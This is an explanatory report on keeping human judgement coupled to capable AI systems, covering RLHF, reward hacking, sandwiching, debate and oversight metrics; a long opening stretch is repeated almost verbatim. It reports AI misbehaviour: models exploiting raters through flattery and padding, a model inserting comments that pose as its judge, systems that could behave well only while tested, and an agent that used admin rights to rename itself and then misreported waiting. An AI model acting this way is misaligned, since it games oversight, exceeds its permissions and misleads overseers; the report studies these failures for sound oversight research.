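# Proposals for Keeping Human Judgement Coupled to Increasingly Capable AI Systems

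## What it means to keep human judgement coupled to an AI system

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the work of checking, correcting and authorising what AI systems learn and do. It is done by the people who rate a chatbot's answers during training and by the engineers, doctors or caseworkers who approve what a finished system proposes. Most oversight assumes that the overseer, who may be a person or a model standing in for one, can tell good work from bad. As systems come to outperform their supervisors, that assumption fails for a growing share of tasks. A person can then remain formally in charge even though their judgement no longer affects what the system learns or does.

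In code review, for example, a developer might open a pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase) containing two thousand lines from a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software on its own. The tests pass and the description reads well. The developer scrolls through, sees nothing odd and approves the change. Whether the developer's judgement is coupled to the system depends on what would have happened differently if they had thought the change was wrong.

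Coupling is the degree to which a different human judgement would have led to a different AI output, action or training signal. It requires that the person's judgement depend on the work and that the outcome depend on the person's judgement. Suppose a developer approves a two-thousand-line code change written by an AI agent. Both conditions hold if the developer would have refused a bad change and the agent would then have had to start again. The first fails if the change was too long to follow, because the developer would not have noticed a problem. The second fails if a colleague would have approved the same code after a refusal. Coupling does not make the judgement right, since a reviewer with poor judgement and a firm veto is still tightly coupled to the code.

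Logs are a poor guide to how closely human judgement is coupled to an AI system. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in popular repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site. About 61% had no recorded review, and AI reviewers alone handled 59% of those that did. A missing record does not prove that nobody looked, and in the repositories where the comparison was possible, people's own pull requests lacked a recorded review slightly more often than the agents' did (35% against 29%). The paper also counts human comments as brief as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as review, though such a comment does not show how much judgement the person exercised.

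### Presence, responsibility and the off switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort human roles by their causal effect on a process. A person is a gate if the process can produce no output without them, and a switch if the process runs by default and they can stop or change it. Someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without thinking, is a gate. The process would halt without them, but their judgement has no effect on the output. By contrast, a supervisor who watches closely and leaves a sound output alone has no effect on that output, but their judgement is still coupled to the system because they would have blocked a bad one.

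Keeping human judgement coupled to an AI system takes more than having a person present. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) requires that an overseer have causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, and the self-control to act on that knowledge.

Even when a person performs the final act, the outcome may not reflect their judgement. In an experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), participants set out to send a cancellation letter with an AI system's help. In one condition, the AI substituted a letter that suspended the arrangement, and 45 of 60 people sent it. Only seven sent a real cancellation, compared with 88% of participants whose AI complied. The study measured intent only after sending, so some participants may have come to prefer suspension. Still, a record of who pressed "send" would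 have looked almost the same in both groups.

A person can also be legally responsible for an AI system without their judgement being coupled to it. *Meaningful human control* (2021) takes two conditions for such control from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons, and tracing requires that its behaviour lead back to at least one person who properly understands it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an arrangement fails tracing if the manager responsible for the system neither understands it nor can change it, and fails tracking if people can intervene only in an emergency. An off switch by itself therefore fails tracking, because it lets a person stop a course of action but not influence the many ordinary choices along the way.

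### Where judgement enters: training and deployment

In deployment, a person approves, corrects or stops a particular action of a finished system. In training, a person's ratings shape what the system will tend to do later, in situations the rater never sees. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, built the original loop, in which people compared short clips of a system's behaviour. For language models, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, the recipe runs as follows:

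1. Developers train a language model until it can follow instructions.
2. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

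The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where *r* is the score. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training picks the scores that best fit the choices people made. Coupling here is diffuse: one changed rating does almost nothing, while a changed habit of rating alters the model's behaviour everywhere.

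Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model compare answers instead. The early large-scale example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI. People write a list of principles, a model criticises and revises its own answers against them, and developers train the model on the revisions. A model then reads pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these picks replace the human comparisons in step 2. People now exercise their judgement in writing the principles and deciding to trust the AI rater, rather than in comparing individual answers.

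Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI preference data is low-noise and high-bias. People disagree with one another and with themselves, but many of their errors cancel out. An AI rater is consistent even in its mistakes, which matters a good deal once a system starts learning from its scores.

### Why optimising against a fallible rater goes wrong

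Reward hacking is learning to score well by exploiting mistakes in the training signal instead of doing the task. It doesn't require ill intent. Each score can be treated as the true quality of an answer plus the rater's error, so the top-scoring answer out of a thousand will tend to be both good and overrated. Training repeats this selection over and over. The system can learn little from random errors, but if raters reliably favour long, confident or flattering answers, it can learn to raise its score by producing them.

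Better reward models help, but a formal result gives reason not to expect them to eliminate reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a stand-in reward unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise it while lowering the true reward. It proves that, if every possible behaviour is open to the system, only trivial stand-ins qualify. Developers must therefore restrict what the system can do or limit how hard it optimises. This is a worst-case result and does not predict how much damage will occur in practice. However, *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) notes that flattery, padding and formatting tricks persist across model generations, with new forms appearing after each fix.

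In these cases, human judgement is still coupled to the system, and the ratings steer the model very effectively towards whatever the raters get wrong. A scheme has to maintain both the connection and the quality of the judgement.

### What capability does to coupling

The capability gap is how far the supervised system exceeds its overseer at a given task. The most obvious effect of a wide gap is that outputs become too hard to check. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. The more complex the code, the more often they accepted revisions that were wrong. Labelling the revision as AI-written made no detectable difference. Yet when Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, 44% said they would block an AI-written change if doubts remained, against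 19% for a human-written one. I would give the experiment more weight than the survey because it measured what developers did.

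## What it means to keep human judgement coupled to an AI system

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the work of checking, correcting and authorising what AI systems learn and do. The people who do it include those who rate a chatbot's answers during training and the engineers, doctors and caseworkers who approve what a finished system proposes. The overseer is the person, or the model standing in for a person, whose judgement the arrangement relies on. Most oversight rests on the assumption that the overseer can tell good work from bad. As systems come to outperform the people who supervise them, that assumption fails for a growing share of tasks. A person can then remain formally in charge even though their judgement no longer affects the outcome.

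Code review is a convenient example of this. A developer opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared codebase, containing two thousand lines written by a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software on its own. The tests pass and the description reads well. The developer scrolls through, sees nothing odd and approves it. What would have happened differently if the developer had thought the change was wrong?

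Coupling is the degree to which a different human judgement would have led to a different AI output, action or training signal. It requires both that the person's view depends on the work and that the outcome depends on the person's view. Suppose a developer approves a two-thousand-line code change written by an AI agent. If the change was too long to follow, the first condition fails, because the developer would not have noticed a bad change either. The second condition holds if a refusal would have made the agent start again, but fails if the same code would have gone to a colleague who approved it. Coupling does not make the judgement right, since a foolish reviewer with a firm veto is also tightly coupled to the code.

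Review logs are a poor guide to how closely human judgement is coupled to an AI system. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in popular GitHub repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, and AI reviewers alone handled 59% of the rest. A missing record does not prove that nobody looked, and in the repositories where comparison was possible, people's own pull requests went unreviewed slightly more often than the agents' did (35% against 29%). Duma and colleagues also counted comments as brief as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review, though a person could write that with or without having examined the code.

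### Presence, responsibility and the off switch

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify human roles by how they causally affect a process. A person is a gate if the process can produce no output without them, and a switch if it runs by default and they can stop or change it. Someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without thinking, is a gate. The process would halt without that person, but their judgement has no effect on it. A supervisor who watches closely and leaves a sound output alone does not affect that output, but their judgement is still coupled to the system because they would have blocked a bad one.

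Human oversight takes more than having a person present. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) requires an overseer to have causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, and the self-control to act on that knowledge.

Even when a person performs the final act, it may not reflect their judgement. In an experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), an AI system helped participants with a cancellation letter. In one condition the AI substituted a letter that asked only for a suspension, and 45 of 60 people sent it. Seven sent a real cancellation, compared with 88% of participants when the AI complied. The experimenters measured intent only after participants had sent their letters, so it is unclear what they understood at the time. Still, a record of who pressed "send" would have looked almost the same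 in both groups.

A person can also be legally responsible for an AI system without their judgement being coupled to it. *Meaningful human control* (2021) takes two conditions for meaningful human control from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons. Tracing requires that its behaviour lead back to at least one person with a proper understanding of it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) interprets these conditions to mean that tracing fails when the manager who answers for a system neither understands it nor can change it, and that tracking fails when the system allows intervention only in an emergency. An off switch alone therefore fails tracking, because it lets a person end a course of action but gives them no say in the ordinary choices along the way.

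### Where judgement enters: training and deployment

In deployment, a person approves, corrects or stops a particular action of a finished system. In training, a person's ratings shape what the system will tend to do later, in situations the rater never sees. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, had people compare short segments of a system's behaviour and trained the system on a reward fitted to their choices. For language models, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the recipe runs as follows:

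1. Developers train a language model until it can follow instructions.
2. People compare answers to the same request and say which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

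The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where *r* is the score. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training picks the scores that best fit the choices people made. Coupling here is diffuse: one changed rating does almost nothing, while a changed habit of rating can alter the model's behaviour everywhere.

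Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model compare answers instead. The earliest documented large-scale example is Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. People write a list of principles, a model criticises and revises its own answers against them, and developers train on the revisions. A model then reads pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. These picks replace the human comparisons in step 2. Human judgement now goes into writing the principles and deciding to trust the AI rater, rather than into comparing individual answers.

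Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI preference data is the opposite. People disagree with one another and with themselves, but many of their mistakes cancel out. An AI rater is more consistent, including in its mistakes, so fewer of them cancel out. This difference matters a good deal once a system is trained on the scores.

### Why optimising against a fallible rater goes wrong

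Reward hacking is learning to score well by exploiting mistakes in the training signal instead of doing the task. It doesn't require ill intent from the system. Each score can be thought of as the true quality of an answer plus the rater's error, so the top-scoring answer out of a thousand will tend to be both good and overrated. Training repeats this selection many times. The system can learn little from random errors, but if raters reliably favour long, confident or flattering answers, it can learn to raise its score by producing them.

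Better reward models help, but a formal result suggests they will not solve the problem completely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a stand-in reward unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise it while lowering the true reward. The paper proves that when every possible behaviour is open to the system, only trivial stand-ins qualify. It recommends restricting what the system can do, limiting how hard it optimises, or giving up on optimising a reward. The proof does not establish how bad the damage will be in practice, but *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) reports that flattery, padding and formatting tricks persist across model generations, and that new forms tend to follow each fix.

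In these cases human judgement is still coupled to the model, because the ratings steer it very effectively, but they steer it towards the raters' mistakes. A scheme therefore has to keep human judgement connected to the model and also keep that judgement good enough to be useful.

### What capability does to coupling

The capability gap is how far the supervised system exceeds its overseer at the task being judged. As it widens, outputs become too hard to check. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Greater complexity made them more likely to accept wrong revisions, and labelling a revision as AI-written had no detectable effect. Yet when Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, 44% said they blocked AI-written changes while doubts remained,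 compared with 19% for human-written ones. People who report caution in a survey may be less cautious when they review a long, plausible change.

Volume is a separate problem, because it wears down reviewers who could have judged any single item. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that set out to double its output with AI. The load on each reviewer doubled, and within months automated review overtook human review in coverage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is little evidence of careless review.

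Some actions happen too fast for a person to intervene. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's automatic emergency braking, which is over before a driver could object. A person can still set the braking thresholds in advance and revise them after seeing the results, so human judgement can enter earlier and in a more general form.

Persuasion is a difficult case for this definition. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes how a system can redistribute an operator's attention and confidence while the operator remains responsible for the decision. If an AI system talks a reviewer into a view, the coupling formally holds, because a different view would still have produced a different outcome. But the reviewer's view now depends more on the system's advocacy than on the work, so the link between the work and the view is lost. Baum and Laux suggest checking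 whether the person could have reached the same judgement by independent means. Deference, which means adopting a position because the AI system gave it, fails this check, and experiments show that it is common.

### Why keep people in the arrangement at all

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons to expect people to remain necessary. First, people may keep some abilities that models lack, which would make a team of people and models harder to fool. Second, models may learn to sabotage the rating process, and societies have far more experience guarding against untrustworthy people than against untrustworthy models. Third, people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI about human preferences. If a good outcome is one that people would endorse on reflection, then people set the standard as well as judging outcomes against it.

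The obvious objection is that a less accurate person only adds errors, and a lot of evidence supports it. In the fact-checking task that Jain and colleagues used, the AI rater was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which human-AI combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Anthropic inserted one clearly dangerous command into the work of each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and an automated check caught 89%. People blocked only six commands that the check missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no real project to lose, but these limitations hardly explain such a large gap.

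The objection seriously weakens the argument from ability, which now applies only to cases where people still outperform AI. In the fact-checking study, people beat the AI rater by 71.3% to 60.5% on the 280 items where it was least confident, and giving them those items raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This complementarity, in which people and AI together do better than either alone, lasts only while such a subset exists and someone can find it. Jain and colleagues accept that without complementarity there is "little rationale for retaining humans in most decision-making loops". The argument from trust holds up better, since an independent checker can be worth having even if it is less accurate on average, but it too depends on how trustworthy AI raters turn out to be.

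The argument from values holds, but more narrowly than its defenders sometimes claim. People can be hasty and inconsistent about what they want, and a good enough model might predict a panel's verdict without the panel meeting. But someone has to test the prediction against actual people, especially in situations nobody has met before, and correctly predicting that people would consent does not mean they have consented. Li and colleagues emphasise this question of authority. They argue that machines can take over checking and execution once people have validated them, while people or their institutions continue to authorise and revise goals. They also prove that a monitor with access only to a system's own records cannot always detect whether the system has drifted from its goal. That proof shows a need for outside information, which a database could sometimes supply. The case for people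 rests instead on authority, and it is close to true by definition for any system whose purpose is to serve them.

The surviving argument justifies human judgement about what the system is for, but it gives no general licence for a person to re-check every result. Claude Code users show a hint of this division, rejecting 3% of permission requests but 39% of the agent's plans, although plans may also just be easier to read. Authority alone does not keep human judgement coupled to the system, because a committee that ratifies principles it cannot understand is in the same position as the developer with two thousand lines of code.

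### The families of proposals

The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which addressed objectives that take too many resources to evaluate frequently. It now means methods for keeping supervision reliable as systems become more capable than their overseers. Google DeepMind prefers "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also suggest merely reviewing more items.

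In direct approval, the simplest and oldest arrangement, a person sees a proposed action or answer and accepts, corrects or refuses it. Several other schemes are built around errors, and this report calls them "error-based" for convenience, though they are not an established school. Some predict where the AI is likely to be wrong and send those cases to a person. Others use a critic, a model that points out flaws in another model's output for an overseer to weigh. Still others try to train a capable model well from human judgements that contain mistakes.

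In debate, AI systems argue against each other and a less capable judge decides who wins, in the hope that a false claim is easier to recognise once an able opponent has attacked it. Amplification divides a hard question into easier ones that AI assistants answer, so that a person can judge the whole by judging its parts. Developers may then add distillation, which trains a model to give the slower process's answers directly.

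## How to test an oversight scheme when people cannot check the answers

To test a scheme such as debate or amplification, researchers have to compare the overseer's verdicts with ground truth, meaning correct answers known independently of the scheme. But people need such a scheme most where no ground truth exists. If developers had reliable answers, they could train on those directly and would not need the overseer. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists the lack of ground truth among the basic obstacles to scalable oversight, which is by definition meant for tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

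Researchers simulate this problem by giving an overseer questions that the overseer cannot answer but somebody else can. They use the known answers only to score the result.

### Sandwiching

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed the best-known version, called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable at some task than one group of people and less capable than another. For instance, developers might train a coding model on feedback from expert software engineers, then try to match its performance with feedback from people who cannot code. Cotra's other examples are long answers about economics or physics, supervised by people who know little about either, and translation, supervised by people who barely know one of the two languages.

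Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a procedure:

1. Researchers choose a task that experts can do and non-experts cannot. The model should have most of the knowledge the task needs, without using it reliably.
2. The non-experts work with the model under the oversight scheme. They may question it or train it, but they get no help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written.
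3. They stop once they are convinced that the model does the task well.
4. The experts now review the model's work for the first time and compare it with that of a model trained under their own supervision.
5. If the non-experts' model falls short, the researchers change the scheme and try again.

A scheme succeeds if the non-experts get about as much out of the model as the experts would have, and if they had good reason to stop when they did. The long-term aim is to eliminate step 4, because nobody will be able to perform it for a system that outperforms every expert. For this reason, Cotra agreed with a commenter on the post that training must use no data from the experts.

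Bowman and colleagues then tried a simplified version, with plain conversation as the oversight scheme. Participants chatted with an Anthropic assistant and chose an answer. One task used exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering school, university and professional subjects. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, to keep them from reading the whole story.

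| Share of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Talking with the model helped participants a great deal, even though it was far weaker than today's systems. But the setting was easier than real oversight. The researchers did not train the model, used answer keys instead of experts, and showed participants the right answer after each question. They also excluded the best participant from each of the two groups of five, because those two people had outscored the model without its help.

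The participants were worse at judging when to stop. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. An overseer without an answer key could not have spotted those errors.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies this design to people who want software built but cannot fully specify or check it, and compares their results with those achieved under expert supervision.

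### What to measure

The most common measure is the change in the judge's accuracy:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with help} - \text{accuracy without help}$$

One test of an oversight scheme is how many more questions a judge gets right with help than alone. But a judge can improve on this measure simply by copying an AI that is usually right, while becoming worse at catching its errors. Suppose the AI gets 90 of 100 questions right. A judge working alone gets 75 right, including 6 of the 10 that the AI gets wrong. With the AI's answers on the screen, the same judge gets 90 right, a gain of 15 points, but catches only 2 of the AI's 10 errors.

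Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. With the forms of assistance they tried, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. For judging coupling, accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong is more useful than overall accuracy, but many reports leave it out.

Accuracy also misleads when most answers are right. Take the same 100 answers, 90 of them correct, and two judges. One accepts everything. The other accepts 81 of the 90 correct answers and rejects 9 of the 10 wrong ones. Both are 90% accurate, but only the second is any use as an overseer. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) separates them:

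$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ab - cd}{\sqrt{(a+c)(a+d)(b+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here *a* is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, *b* the wrong answers it rejects, *c* the wrong answers it accepts and *d* the correct answers it rejects. The coefficient runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than a coin toss) to 1 (always right). The discerning judge scores

$$\frac{81 \cdot 9 - 1 \cdot 9}{\sqrt{82 \cdot 90 \cdot 10 \cdot 18}} \approx 0.62$$

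The formula for the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) gives zero divided by zero for a judge who accepts everything. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) shows that this can sensibly count as 0. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tracks a judge's MCC while a model trains on the judge's verdicts, and treats a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking.

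Performance gap recovered (PGR) puts a result on a scale between a weak baseline and a strong ceiling:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recounts how Burns and colleagues defined a measure for strong models trained on a weak model's labels. It is the share of the gap between a baseline and a ceiling that a method recovers. Their baseline was the weak model's own score, and their ceiling was the score of a strong model trained on ground truth. If the baseline is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that scores 70% recovers half the gap. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) points out that the measure breaks down if the baseline is higher than the ceiling.

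PGR depends heavily on its two endpoints, the baseline and the ceiling. In Bowman and colleagues' MMLU results, PGR is 55% if the baseline is people alone and 40% if it is the model alone with its best prompting. A high PGR can also correspond to a small gain in accuracy. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap, raising accuracy from a baseline of 72.6% to 74.7%, with a ceiling of 77.3%. That ceiling came from a single training run. If its true value were at the lower end of the 95% interval, the same two-point gain would give a PGR of about 66%.

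None of these measures shows what the AI stands to gain by lying. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, illustrate the problem with a judge who believes whatever the AI says. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on school maths problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. The credulous judge would therefore be more than 90% accurate while providing no oversight at all. Their alternative, the agent score difference (ASD), compares two runs of the same question:

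$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

In one run the AI argues for the true answer, and *p*<sub>true</sub> is the probability the judge then gives that answer. In the other run the AI argues for the false answer, and *p*<sub>false</sub> is the probability the judge then gives the false answer. If the judge believes an honest AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29, so honesty is rewarded slightly more than lying. The credulous judge believes both completely, which gives an ASD of 0. ASD is therefore good at detecting deference, although it requires a model that will argue for falsehoods on request.

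### How the design tilts the result

A test needs an overseer who is weaker than the AI, and one way to create that gap is to withhold information from the overseer. In many debate experiments, the judge has to answer questions about a story that only the debaters can read. This is easy to set up and ensures that the debaters know more than the judge, but a debater can help just by quoting the right passage. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks once the judge can see the text, which suggests that part of the benefit came from delivering evidence rather than from better checking. A developer reviewing a two-thousand-line pull request can have all the code and still be unable to tell whether it is correct, so withholding information is a poor model of that situation.

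The alternative is a capability gap, in which a less able judge sees everything the AI sees. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, uses expert-level questions that are beyond the judge's ability. The size of the gap varies widely between tests. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the debater could solve 62.5% of a set of visual puzzles alone and the judge 12.5%. In another, on programming problems, the figures were 73.7% and 65.2%. Both count as a weaker judge overseeing a stronger model, but in the second the judge could solve most of the problems alone. Kenton and colleagues add that their judge and the model it supervised had similar designs and training data, so a person supervising a far more capable AI might fail in different ways.

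Models are much cheaper to use as judges than people, but the two can give different results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the difference in its title from an analysis of 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. Results also depend on which model is the judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small judge changed its verdict 32% of the time when the answers swapped places, compared with 12% to 15% for stronger judges. Having copies of the same small model vote hardly helped, because their errors were almost perfectly correlated.

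The judge's prior beliefs also matter, because any scheme will appear to work if the judge already knew the answer. Carro and colleagues therefore asked each judge for an answer and a confidence rating before the debate, and arranged the groups so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. This let them count how many people the debate corrected and how many it misled.

In the human experiment, accuracy on questions with two options rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Someone who abandoned a false belief and guessed at random would score 50% on average, so about half of the rise could come from doubt alone. The comparison group started at 51.3% and could not improve in this way, so the comparison favours debate more than it appears to.

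That comparison group heard a consultant, a single AI that argues for one answer to the judge. Consultancy is the usual baseline for debate. If the experimenters assign the answer at random, half the time the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer, and almost any scheme that presents both sides should do better. Elasky and colleagues let the consultant defend the answer it had reached itself, a harder baseline to beat. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that this version depends on current models being honest, and future ones may not be. Both concerns are fair, and a study that reports only one kind of consultancy addresses only one of them.

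The most important choice is probably whether the AI has trained against the judge. Bowman and colleagues' assistant was fixed, so it had no opportunity to learn what these people would fall for. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, by contrast, Wang (2026) trained a small model on school maths problems, using approval from a judge of the same size as the reward. After 150 training steps, the judge accepted 99% of the model's answers to new problems, up from 78%, while the share that was correct fell from 61% to 43%. The same training with an answer key in place of the judge raised accuracy by about five percentage points, so the judge's verdicts caused the decline.

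In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, a model trained on a judge's verdicts without a critic learned to insert comments posing as the judge or as an opponent. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. This is judge hacking, meaning reward hacking that exploits a judge's systematic errors. A test with an untrained model would have missed it, so results from a fixed assistant are best read as a measure of how well a scheme works before a model has been trained against it.

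### What these tests cannot show

Staged tests use only questions that somebody can settle. The questions that matter most for oversight may be different in kind, so good test results don't guarantee that a scheme will work on them. Cotra argues by induction that success should carry over. If the same tools let people at several levels of ability supervise models in several fields, there is no particular reason for the tools to fail just as models overtake the best human. This argument is reasonable for a small step past human ability, but much weaker for a large one.

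Sandwiching is weaker still for tasks without a clear answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how far an experiment on one model bears on whether another model is scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). Experts are likely to disagree about such questions, so the final step of a sandwiching experiment would have no agreed standard. Kenton and colleagues, who worked only with checkable maths, warn that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasion from sound reasoning in subjective domains.

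It is hard to show that the benefit of an oversight scheme carries over even to closely related questions. Carro and colleagues had some judges read a debate on one claim and then answer a question about a related claim. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as the benefit carrying over, but the increase was far from statistically significant (p = 1.0).

A system that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over. Cotra concedes that sandwiching does not address this problem directly, but hopes that milder cases will appear first and give researchers something to study. In the meantime, researchers imitate a dishonest system by instructing a model to mislead. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume current models can act out misaligned behaviour reasonably well. Kenton and colleagues told models to give wrong answers, but training for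 the judge's approval soon overrode the instruction. They call this a relatively mild stress test.

A model told to mislead does so whenever the experimenter asks, but a system with its own aims could answer honestly throughout the test and deceive its overseers later, on the one occasion that mattered to it. Even if that single lapse happened during the test, it would barely change an average score. For this reason, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest reporting a scheme's worst scores, which would help with rare failures but not with a system that waits until testing has ended.

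### A checklist for reading a reported result

- Which baseline did the scheme beat? Look for the judge working alone with the same material, and for the size of the gain in percentage points as well as any share of a gap.
- Which judge gave the verdicts? Check whether it was a person or a model, how accurate it was before it received help, and how often it caught the AI's errors.
- Which gap separated the judge from the AI? Find out whether the judge lacked information, time or ability, and how well it could have done the task alone.
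- How much optimisation pressure did the judge face? Ask whether the AI trained on the judge's verdicts, for how long, and whether the reported score is the peak or the end of training. Without ground truth, nobody would know when to stop at the peak.

The studies above give very different answers to these questions:

| Study | Baseline | Judge | Gap | Pressure on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
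| Bowman and colleagues | People alone; model alone | Non-expert people | Knowledge (MMLU); time (QuALITY) | None: fixed assistant |
| Elasky and colleagues | AI defending its own answer | Weaker models | Capability, nothing hidden | None: fixed debaters |
| Carro and colleagues | Judge's earlier answer; consultancy | Non-expert people; weaker models | Expertise or capability, nothing hidden | None: fixed debaters |
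| Kenton and colleagues | Same judge without a critic | One weaker model | Capability, opening up during training | Extended training on its verdicts |

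## Human approval and intervention, and whether the person really decides

Coding agents use direct approval when they ask permission before running a command, as do diagnostic tools when they suggest a finding for a doctor to confirm. The scheme needs no second AI and is easy to set up, but a recorded approval does not show that anyone checked the work.

### Before, during or after the action

A person can approve each action before it happens, watch the system at work with the power to interrupt it, or review the results afterwards. These arrangements make different demands:

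| Arrangement | The person must see | The person must know | The person must be able to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The exact action and what it will change | Whether the action serves the task, and what a bad one looks like | Refuse or edit it, with time to think and no way round a refusal |
| Supervision with power to interrupt | A live, readable account of what the system is doing | What normal progress looks like, and how fast harm could follow | Halt the system safely before the harm is done |
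| Review afterwards | The finished work and a record of how the system produced it | Enough to test or redo the parts that matter | Reject the work, reverse its effects and change later runs |

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure by an agent in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. It used its administrator rights in the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

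Only two of the agent's 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. A person asked to approve just those two could have stopped the problem at the start, but might well have approved both without checking them if asked to approve all 98. A supervisor who read only the status reports would have seen an agent waiting for an answer. A reviewer would have found that the task was not done and might have noticed the renamed account.

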